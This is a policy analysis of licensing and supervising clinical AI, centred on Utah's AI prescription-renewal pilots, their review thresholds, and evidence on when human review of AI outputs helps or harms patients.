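For blood-pressure renewals, a better entry test would use real patients, including some who should not get a renewal because they have started another drug or feel faint when they stand. The test would count how often the AI missed these patients. It would have to be large, because a system that handled 3,000 renewals without a serious error could still have a true error rate as high as about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service that issued a million renewals a year would make about 1,000 serious errors.

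Tests of this size are feasible. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a randomised trial that recruited for less than three months and analysed 9,347 patient visits. The model cost about four US cents per patient. However, the AI in that trial assisted clinicians, and a trial of a system working alone would need more safeguards.

Testing software has one advantage over testing a profession, whose members vary widely. Every copy of a model version is the same, so a large trial of that version is a much better guide to how other copies will perform, provided that the patients and setting are similar.

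### Who holds the licence, and how to discipline software

Bressman and colleagues would license the AI system, Bergman would license a particular model for a particular setting, and the Cicero bill would license a company. Licensing a company makes it easier to find someone to pay compensation. The Cicero bill requires malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, a bond of at least $50,000 and a named physician as medical director.

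The medical director would not automatically be liable for the AI's mistakes, though. The bill also limits damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period if the company substantially followed the rules and was not grossly negligent. Injured patients could therefore receive less compensation when the least is known about the system's safety.

The threat of losing their livelihood gives doctors a strong reason to be careful. An AI model has no livelihood, so disciplinary penalties have to influence the company behind it. Correcting a model can be easier than retraining a doctor, because one patch can fix every copy, but suspending it is harder. A suspended nurse's patients can often see another nurse, whereas suspending a widely used AI service would cut off all of its patients on the same day.

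A regulator might hesitate to suspend a service that has become the only source of care in some areas. The Cicero bill requires companies to plan for closure and to transfer patients' data within 72 hours, which would preserve the records but not provide another clinician. Bressman and colleagues propose a public database of disciplined models. The database would also need to track companies, or a developer could release much the same system under a new name.

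It is also unclear who has the expertise to make these decisions. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, call licensing AI a "clever thought experiment" and welcome its flexibility. But they doubt that the medical board system, though well suited to licensing clinicians, will transfer easily to AI. They expect some central regulation to remain necessary, because somebody must assess a model's potential for harm before anyone uses it. Morrell and colleagues also question whether state medical boards would want the work or be able to do it. Utah's board learned of the state's AI prescribing pilot only after the pilot had started.

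### Capture by incumbents or by vendors

The Cicero bill is designed to stop health professions from using regulation to keep AI out. Its statement of purpose says that oversight should protect public health "rather than the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions". An earlier version, the Cicero Institute's *The AI Medical Services Act*, included a longer finding that nothing in the law was intended to preserve any health profession's market share or boundaries. Neither version includes a similar warning about the economic interests of AI companies.

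The bill supports this aim with a voting rule. The director of the state's licensing division would make most decisions, with advice from a nine-member board. But the director would need the approval of six members to adopt a rule that materially narrowed the scope of licensed AI services or made it materially harder for companies to enter the market. For such a rule, the director would also need substantial evidence of a risk to patients and would have to choose the least restrictive way of dealing with it. Widening the scope would not require this vote.

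The rule responds to a reasonable concern that a board of physicians might treat AI as North Carolina's dental board treated teeth whiteners. But it lets any four members block a restriction, and the bill reserves four seats for experts in fields such as AI, health technology and patient safety. The bill does not bar people with a financial stake in AI companies from those seats, although a state's general ethics laws might.

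The bill also presumes that AI services are authorised unless data show a specific risk, so the regulator bears the burden of proof. England's dispute over physician associates centred on who should bear that burden. The evidence there was inconclusive, and under the Cicero bill similarly inconclusive evidence would favour the company. The director could still suspend an individual company's licence without the board's approval, but other licensing boards could not restrict the use of a licensed service.

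Some of the changes between the two versions also favoured companies. The earlier bill would have created an independent board to grant licences, with seats for a physician, a nurse, a pharmacist and a psychologist. It also required companies to keep a record of every version of their AI so that investigators could reconstruct a decision. The August version exempts parts that a company cannot access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model, which could leave investigators unable to replay the most important step. It also dropped a ban on nudging patients towards products for financial gain. But it made two years the normal minimum for a provisional licence, rather than the maximum as in the earlier version.

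Bergman's federal office could face pressure from developers, whose fees would fund it, and from the organisations that accredit physicians' training or certify specialists, which would help set its tests. The Cicero bill puts a state official above the board, much as the Supreme Court wanted in the dentists' case, but the official would need six votes to tighten the rules.

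## Utah's prescription renewals: widening an AI system's role in stages

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. Patients answer questions from a chatbot made by Doctronic, a health technology company, and the system decides whether to recommend a renewal. At first a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. If the results are good enough, the system will issue renewals by itself and physicians will check them afterwards. The state hopes easier renewals will stop patients from running out of medicine, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

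Utah let the system renew prescriptions under a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that suspends certain rules for one company for a limited time so the state can test an AI use. It did not license the system or change its prescribing laws. The legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run this programme. Its director, Zach Boyd, explained in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the agreements are meant for products without a "good regulatory pathway", because the law is unclear or against them. Two earlier agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers and software that helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

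### What the contract allows

Under the signed contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for letting its unlicensed AI authorise renewals. The division also will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled. The AI must meet most of the rules for telehealth providers, but it need not keep medical records for its patients. Privacy and disclosure laws still apply. The contract runs for 12 months from October 2025, with one possible extension of up to a year, and either side can end it at any time.

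The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. It covers about 190 drugs, including treatments for asthma, diabetes and depression, but no controlled substances or injectable drugs.

Amlodipine, a common blood-pressure tablet, is on the list, so a patient whose steady prescription is running out could use the service. The patient proves their identity online and photographs the bottle. Doctronic then checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network with records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. The AI asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, new illnesses, other medicines and any blood tests the drug requires.

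The AI must escalate the case to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the patient's answers suggest a complication. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Most of the automatic triggers depend on what patients report, so they may miss a patient who doesn't know their kidneys have begun to fail.

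### Who answers for a harmful renewal

The contract makes Doctronic responsible for monitoring and operating the system, and it leaves injured patients free to sue. It does not settle whether a court should judge the AI's decision by the same standard as a physician's. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar who examined the pilot in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for such injuries.

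Doctronic's terms of service made the problem worse by asserting that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Four months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals. In later slides for the medical licensing board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the office listed changes to the terms among its improvements to the pilot.

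Utah's later contract with Nolla Health appears to protect patients less than its contract with Doctronic, which preserves legal remedies for anyone "harmed" by the AI. In the Nolla contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the equivalent clause covers people who are "physically harmed" and excludes matters related to the relief the state has granted.

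### Three agreements and their stages

Utah's second prescribing agreement was with Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and it must hand the patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. Nolla's AI goes further by issuing initial prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three agreements reduce physician review in stages.

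| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Renews about 190 drugs | Renews psychiatric maintenance drugs | Starts and renews topical acne drugs |
| Physician approves each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 250 requests; agreement must exceed 98% | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests; agreement must exceed 99% | 500 patients |
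| Physician reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | Random sample each month | Sample each week |

Doctronic's contract requires the company to measure how often physicians agree with the AI but doesn't set a minimum rate, so the state has to judge whether a result is good enough after seeing it. The 250 patients are a total for all the drugs, which is little more than one patient per drug. A problem with a rarely used drug could easily go unnoticed until physicians had stopped approving renewals in advance. Legion's list is shorter, so the same number of cases provides more information about each drug.

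Fierce Healthcare described Doctronic's second phase as a check of 10% of cases. The contract requires physicians to review every case in that phase, although the office can approve changes in writing.

### What the thresholds can show

To exceed 98% agreement with the reviewing physicians on 250 requests, Legion's AI can disagree with them on at most four. Four is 1.6% of 250, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for the true disagreement rate extends to about 4%. In the next stage, the AI can disagree on at most nine of 1,000 requests, and the interval then extends to about 1.7%.

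The table gives the chance that systems with different true rates of disagreement would pass each stage, assuming that the requests are independent and the system does not change.

| True rate of disagreement | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Less than 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Less than 1% |

The second stage is much better at stopping a weak system, but by then the AI is already issuing prescriptions before a physician reviews them. A system with a true rate of 2%, twice what the second stage is meant to allow, has a 44% chance of reaching that stage.

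Serious harm is rarer than disagreement and needs more cases to detect. If the true rate of serious harm is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 1,250 independent cases is:

(1 − *p*)¹²⁵⁰

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0024. A perfect record over both stages would therefore be compatible with a rate of one serious harm in about 400 renewals.

Even these figures hold only if somebody notices each harm. Doctronic must report adverse outcomes it learns of, but a patient who has a bad reaction may go to a hospital or their usual doctor instead of contacting Doctronic. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) pointed out that the physician who wrote the original prescription may not know that Doctronic has renewed it.

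### Why agreement is not the same as a good outcome

A physician who agrees with a renewal judges that it looks appropriate that day. The patient's outcome, which determines whether it was appropriate, may take months to become clear. The physician also relies on the history the AI took. If the AI's questions don't cover fainting, the history will omit that the patient has fainted, and the physician may agree with a wrong decision.

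High agreement is also easy to achieve when most requests are safe. Suppose that one request in 200 is unsafe and that the reviewing physicians catch every unsafe one. A program that approved every request would agree with them 99.5% of the time and have about a 96% chance of passing both of Legion's stages. An entry test that included patients who should not get a renewal would expose such a program.

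Disagreements also vary in importance. One physician may want a routine blood test, while another may spot a dangerous combination of drugs, but an agreement rate gives both the same weight. Utah has partly addressed this by having each disagreement rated for risk. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the reported cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

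### The first published results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and thought the rest overly cautious. Overall, physicians agreed with about 85% of the AI's decisions.

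Fierce Healthcare reported that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. When a reviewer asked for more information, a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one physician found renewal appropriate. That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. The second review could therefore raise the figure, but it could not catch a renewal that the first physician had wrongly approved.

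The office told the medical board that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. To establish that, two physicians would need to review the same ordinary cases separately, including those the first physician approved.

Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's 98% threshold. Doctronic's contract sets no such threshold, so its AI has not failed a test, and the two agreements may define disagreement differently. But if the state applied Legion's standard to Doctronic, the pilot could not yet move to its second phase.

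Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after learning which escalations were overly cautious. The change might help patients who would otherwise wait for a physician. But it would make the earlier results weaker evidence, because they came from a more cautious version of the system. The office has said it is in no hurry to reduce this caution.

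About seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, and the office had started an independent review of the data. In October, Utah announced outside evaluators along with its new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, also joined the state's effort, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

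### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. All 11 were physicians or physician assistants, and the state had not consulted them before the launch. They argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that without that reassessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

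The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before its launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They described the board's role as advisory and objected that it had prepared the letter outside a public meeting. The board addressed that objection in May by voting unanimously in an open meeting to ratify the letter, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The board's two public members, who had not signed the letter, were present.

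The state's main argument is reasonable for the first phase. While a physician approves each renewal, suspending the pilot would prevent few harms and would stop data collection. But the argument does not support moving to the second phase, when the AI would act before the physician. The American College of Physicians (2026) focused on that step, urging the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe. It warned that agreement rates alone could not show this.

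The objections also led to changes. In its May memo, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, after members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about it and other drugs. It also proposed extra questions, physician visits and up-to-date laboratory results for patients taking certain anti-clotting drugs. For chlorthalidone, another blood-pressure tablet, the office proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days.

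The memo also considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full medical record. It acknowledged that these records matter most in chronic disease, which is the use the pilot tests. But about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care clinician, and requiring the full record would exclude patients who had no accessible record and declined a free telehealth appointment. The office chose to encourage patients to share their records and to ask those who refused why.

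It reasoned partly that the list already excluded the drugs for which a record mattered most, including those needing routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the same memo's request for laboratory results before some of the remaining drugs could be renewed.

### Bressman's criticism and the FDA's position

*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) quotes Eric Bressman, who has proposed a full licensing system for clinical AI, as saying that Utah was "giving something that is not human a medical license", whatever the state preferred to call it. The agreement is legally only a promise not to enforce certain rules, but it lets the AI do licensed work without the examinations and supervised training that physicians complete before they are licensed.

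Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether its system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The same question applies to Doctronic, since the FDA's exemption for clinical software covers tools that support a professional's decision. The FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That lets the pilot continue, but it is not a finding that the system is safe or lawful.

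### Who gets to decide

Utah's physicians won their changes to the drug list and protocols only after the service was open to patients, whereas in most fights over nurse practitioners the bargaining came before the change. In Wisconsin, for example, physicians could oppose a bill and win conditions before nurses gained independence. Utah's physicians had no bill on Doctronic to oppose, because the legislature had already given the office a general power to make such agreements. The Department of Veterans Affairs also overrode physicians' objections when it widened nurses' roles, but it first published its proposal and invited comments.

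Utah's board has much less power than North Carolina's dental board, which on its own drove competitors out of teeth whitening. An agency outside the profession can overrule Utah's board, which reduces the risk that physicians will block AI to protect their own work. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, argued that the agency should still defer to the board on medical questions because the agency has expertise in technology policy but no role in licensing medicine.

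There is a strong case for consulting the incumbents early, although deferring to them completely would give them a veto. The office accepted that flecainide should come off the list, so asking the board before the launch might have kept the drug off it from the start. The office has a conflict of interest too, because its mission includes fostering innovation and it judges the results of pilots it chose to approve. Its new advisory group brings in clinicians and critics, including Mello, as well as a partner in a venture capital firm.

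At a joint meeting in June, board member James Sutton complained that discussion had started with how to use AI in this way instead of whether to, according to the Utah Medical Board's minutes. By then the office was asking the board to help it evaluate about 40 more proposals.

Nolla's agreement shows how quickly the role has widened. Topical acne drugs are less dangerous than many of the drugs on Doctronic's list, but Nolla's AI has to decide on a new treatment from photographs and a patient's answers. Leng set a similar limit for physician associates in England, restricting their work with undiagnosed patients. Physicians approve the AI's prescriptions in advance for only 100 patients. Even if none of them were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be about 3%.

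## Supervision: when a human check makes a role safer

Most compromises over a new clinical role rely on physician supervision, as in Arkansas's agreements for nurse practitioners (NPs) and the first phase of Utah's AI renewals. Supervision can take four forms: the physician approves each decision before it takes effect, stays available on call, reviews a sample of finished cases, or writes a protocol in advance.

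| Kind of supervision | With a nurse practitioner | With an AI system | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | A physician co-signs each prescription | A physician approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | Mistakes the physician fails to notice |
| Availability on call | A physician answers the NP's calls | The system hands difficult cases to a physician | Difficult cases that look easy |
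| Review of a sample | A physician reads some of the NP's charts | A physician checks 5–10% of renewals each month | Harm done before the review, and rare mistakes outside the sample |
| Written protocol | A list of drugs the NP may prescribe | A list of drugs, and of answers that trigger a handover | Situations its writers did not foresee |

Approval before action is the only kind of supervision in which a person checks every decision before it affects the patient. It also takes the most supervisor time, because the work grows with the number of cases. Many agreements combine several kinds of supervision. In Arkansas, for example, the physician signs a protocol and is then available by telephone.

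### What collaborative agreements require in practice

Besides a protocol, a state may require physicians to review an NP's charts, or require the NP to work within a set distance of the physician. *Evaluating the Impact of Executive Orders Lifting* (*Journal of Nursing Regulation*, 2023) lists both as unnecessary barriers to NPs' work. Some agreements also require the physician's signature or co-signature. *APRN COVID-19 Waiver Study* (Martin and Zhong, 2021), a survey of advanced practice nurses in 26 states, covered this term among others.

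Many nurses pay for this supervision. A national survey by Martin and Alexander, in *The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements*, found that fees often exceeded $6,000 a year and reached $50,000. Nurses in rural areas and nurse-run clinics were one and a half to six times more likely than others to be charged a fee. Nurses who faced distance rules, fees or a change of supervisor reported restrictions on their care 30% to 59% more often, according to NCSBN, the council of nursing boards. In a South Carolina survey, 67% of respondents called the need for a collaborating physician a barrier, and some worried that the physician could end the agreement (South Carolina Nurse).

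These figures come from nurses, who have an interest in ending the agreements, and only 14.2% of those whom Martin and Zhong approached replied. Charging a fee doesn't show that a physician supervises poorly, since reading charts carefully takes time and the physician may take on legal risk. But the surveys report what supervision costs, not how many mistakes the physicians caught, and without that number we can't tell whether a co-signature makes patients safer.

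### When review adds more errors than it removes

A simple model shows why the number matters. Suppose that an AI system's outputs are either right or wrong, and that a reviewer accepts or reverses each one. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then:

Error rate after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

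The first term counts the errors that the reviewer misses, and the second counts the new errors that the reviewer introduces. Review lowers the total only if *e* is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*). In the table's invented example, the reviewer catches 40% of errors and wrongly overturns 3% of correct outputs, so the break-even value of *e* is about 7%.

| AI's error rate | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer introduces | Error rate after review |
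|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 2.97% | 3.57% |
| 5% | 3% | 2.85% | 5.85% |
| 20% | 12% | 2.4% | 14.4% |

A reviewer who improves a weak system can make a strong one worse, so the reviewer has to become more reluctant to overturn outputs as the system improves. If 1% of a system's outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches 40% of those errors, the review does more good than harm only if the reviewer wrongly overturns fewer than about one in 250 correct outputs.

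The model treats all errors as equally serious, which is its biggest omission. Renewing blood-pressure tablets for someone who keeps fainting could cause a serious fall, whereas wrongly refusing a safe renewal may only mean that the patient has to make a telephone call. If each of the AI's errors did ten times as much harm as a wrong reversal, the break-even error rate would drop from 7% to about 0.7%, and reviewing a system with a 5% error rate would reduce the total harm by about a third. Requiring approval before the system acts is therefore most justified when its mistakes are dangerous and the reviewer's are easy to correct.

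The model also leaves out the reviewer's time and the delay to the patient. It assumes that a reviewer who spots an error replaces it with the right answer, and it doesn't allow for a reviewer asking for more information before deciding. It holds *d* and *f* constant, although both probably change with the reviewer's workload, experience and trust in the machine.

### How many wrong answers reviewers catch

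Experiments on automation bias give rough values for *d*. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several. In one, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 19.8% of the time and very experienced ones 45.5%. All of them rated about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right.

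Those two percentages correspond directly to *d*, so the invented figure of 40% is not pessimistic. But the experiment probably exaggerates the problem. The researchers built up trust with ten correct suggestions, then made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether physicians trained to use AI would still follow bad advice. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. In the summer of 2025 they worked through six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

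The physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. Because the flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, the effect on those cases was probably about twice the average.

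Training did not make these physicians immune to flawed AI recommendations, but the trial does not show that training is useless, since, as Sánchez points out, every participant had been trained. The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the 14 points may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the effect of bad advice. A physician who ignored the flawed recommendations entirely might still have scored below the group that received sound ones.

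A machine's failure to flag a problem can also mislead reviewers. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the prompts. Reviewers might therefore catch more errors if they reached their own view before seeing the machine's output. With *f* at 3%, raising *d* from 39% to 71% would lower the break-even point from about 7% to 4%. But the machine saves hardly any time if the reviewer works out every case independently.

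In another experiment that Sánchez cites, incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. A physician who co-signs a nurse practitioner's notes may be just as likely to accept a confident error as one who checks an AI system's output.

### Breast screening and the second radiologist

Review does more good when it focuses on the cases most likely to contain errors. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this in breast screening, where European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every scan. The second reading finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, but it doubles the work.

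In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an AI system gave each scan in the intervention group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. Radiologists knew the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists saw the marks only after a first look without them. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

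*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final analysis, which covered nearly 106,000 women. The analysis counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening or within two years. These are the trial's best measure of harm from a missed cancer.

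| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. The ratio of interval cancers was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore narrowly ruled out a 20% increase, the most the researchers had decided in advance to accept, but it did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

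This trial is the best evidence that a service can safely cut human review, because it was large, assigned women at random and followed them for long enough to find missed cancers. It has limits as a guide to other roles. A radiologist still looked at every scan, so the trial did not test AI working alone. The AI both decided how many radiologists would look at each scan and helped them spot cancers, and the trial cannot separate the two effects. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers found would never have caused illness.

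### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who relies on AI every day may become worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 to highlight possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI (Budzyń et al., 2025, summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

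The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of adenomas per procedure did not change significantly, and the number of advanced ones stayed almost the same.

Several things besides lost skill could explain the fall. The patients examined before and after the software arrived differed in sex and in how often they were sedated, and the study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel. Tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous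 growths*). He also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they may have changed their habits instead.

The result is a reason to test for loss of skill, but it is too weak to establish how large the loss is. If the effect is real, *d* will fall the longer a system is in use, even if the first trials of human review went well. MASAI would not have detected this, because its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with AI, so they kept practising without it. Radiologists in a service that used AI for every scan would not get that practice.

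People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills it requires. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. Those who had an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about it afterwards, compared with 67% for those who did not. They did particularly badly at diagnosing errors in code, which a future supervisor would need to do, though the trial measured learning from only a single task.

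### An AI that takes the history and leaves advice to a physician

Google tested a form of approval before action modelled partly on the supervision of nurse practitioners. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE, the company's system for diagnostic conversations, designed to question patients without giving them individual medical advice. The paper defines such advice as a diagnosis, or a recommendation such as a test or treatment, tailored to the patient.

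The process has three steps:

1. AMIE questions the patient by text, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to narrow it down. A second AI agent screens each reply for medical advice and rewrites it if necessary.
2. AMIE writes a structured note with its findings, proposed diagnoses and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
3. A physician reads the note and the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

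The physician can do this later, so live supervision isn't needed. By contrast, a general practitioner must rate every reply from Mo, a chatbot used by the French health company Alan, within 15 minutes.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Half involved conditions that British government guidance expects physician associates to diagnose or manage independently, and half involved conditions it does not. Each actor repeated the scenario with AMIE, with a primary care physician early in independent practice, and with an NP or physician assistant. The clinicians, like AMIE, had to withhold advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had taken the history.

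| Result | AMIE | NPs and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct, as graded by AI | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Supervisor sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Supervisor's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

The last row fits the error model. Supervisors improved the weaker drafts more often than AMIE's, and their review did more harm than good to AMIE's diagnoses, making them worse in 21.7% of cases. But physicians also corrected details that AMIE had invented and added missing safety advice. Vedadi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in overall quality after editing, and they suspect that physicians' standards for judging notes work badly for those written by AI.

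The study is weak evidence about how the three groups of clinicians compare in ordinary work. Physicians normally give advice as they go, and nobody had trained them to hold it back or to consult by text. One told a pregnant patient that she needed blood tests that the supervisor had not yet approved. The NPs and physician assistants also had more years of experience than the physicians. None of the patients was really ill, and the company that built the system ran the study.

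Supervising AMIE took physicians about 40% less time than conducting a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. That saving is useful, but a service would save far more time if AMIE worked alone, and supervisors found the reviewing demanding.

### The case against a mandatory human check

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks this asks too much of clinicians. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), he accepts that regulators and hospitals can test a system before use, but says they leave much of the remaining work to whoever is with the patient.

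The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* argues that most clinicians lack the training to recognise a flawed model. Studies have found that they often miss bias even with tools meant to expose it. They also lack time, especially in poorly funded hospitals, which are the least able to test systems themselves. A rule that relies on the clinician therefore protects patients least in these hospitals, where they most need protection.

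For now, Price would give clinicians narrow, clearly defined checking duties, with training and support. In the longer term, he wants the FDA to test systems on the assumption that few experts will be watching, and auditors to check random samples once the systems are in use. This would shift human oversight from approving actions in advance to better testing before systems are used and review afterwards.

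Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla went further in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They also argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, a physician who corrects it will probably make care worse.

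Its main evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that combining people with AI improved results where people did better than AI, but produced worse results than AI alone where AI did better. The article suggests this happens because experts tend to distrust algorithms and override good advice, which raises *f*, and because relying on AI erodes their skill, which lowers *d*.

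A trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, supports the same conclusion. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases, compared with 74% for those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, as Sánchez reports. The physicians with access to GPT-4 evidently had better answers available and often failed to use them. Models have improved greatly since then, which probably strengthens this part of the argument.

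The argument is weaker for real patients because, as Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge, most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. In one comparison they cite, the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Average accuracy also doesn't reflect how serious each mistake is, so a reviewer could lower a system's score while still preventing its most dangerous mistakes. Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in that company and has a stake in OpenAI.

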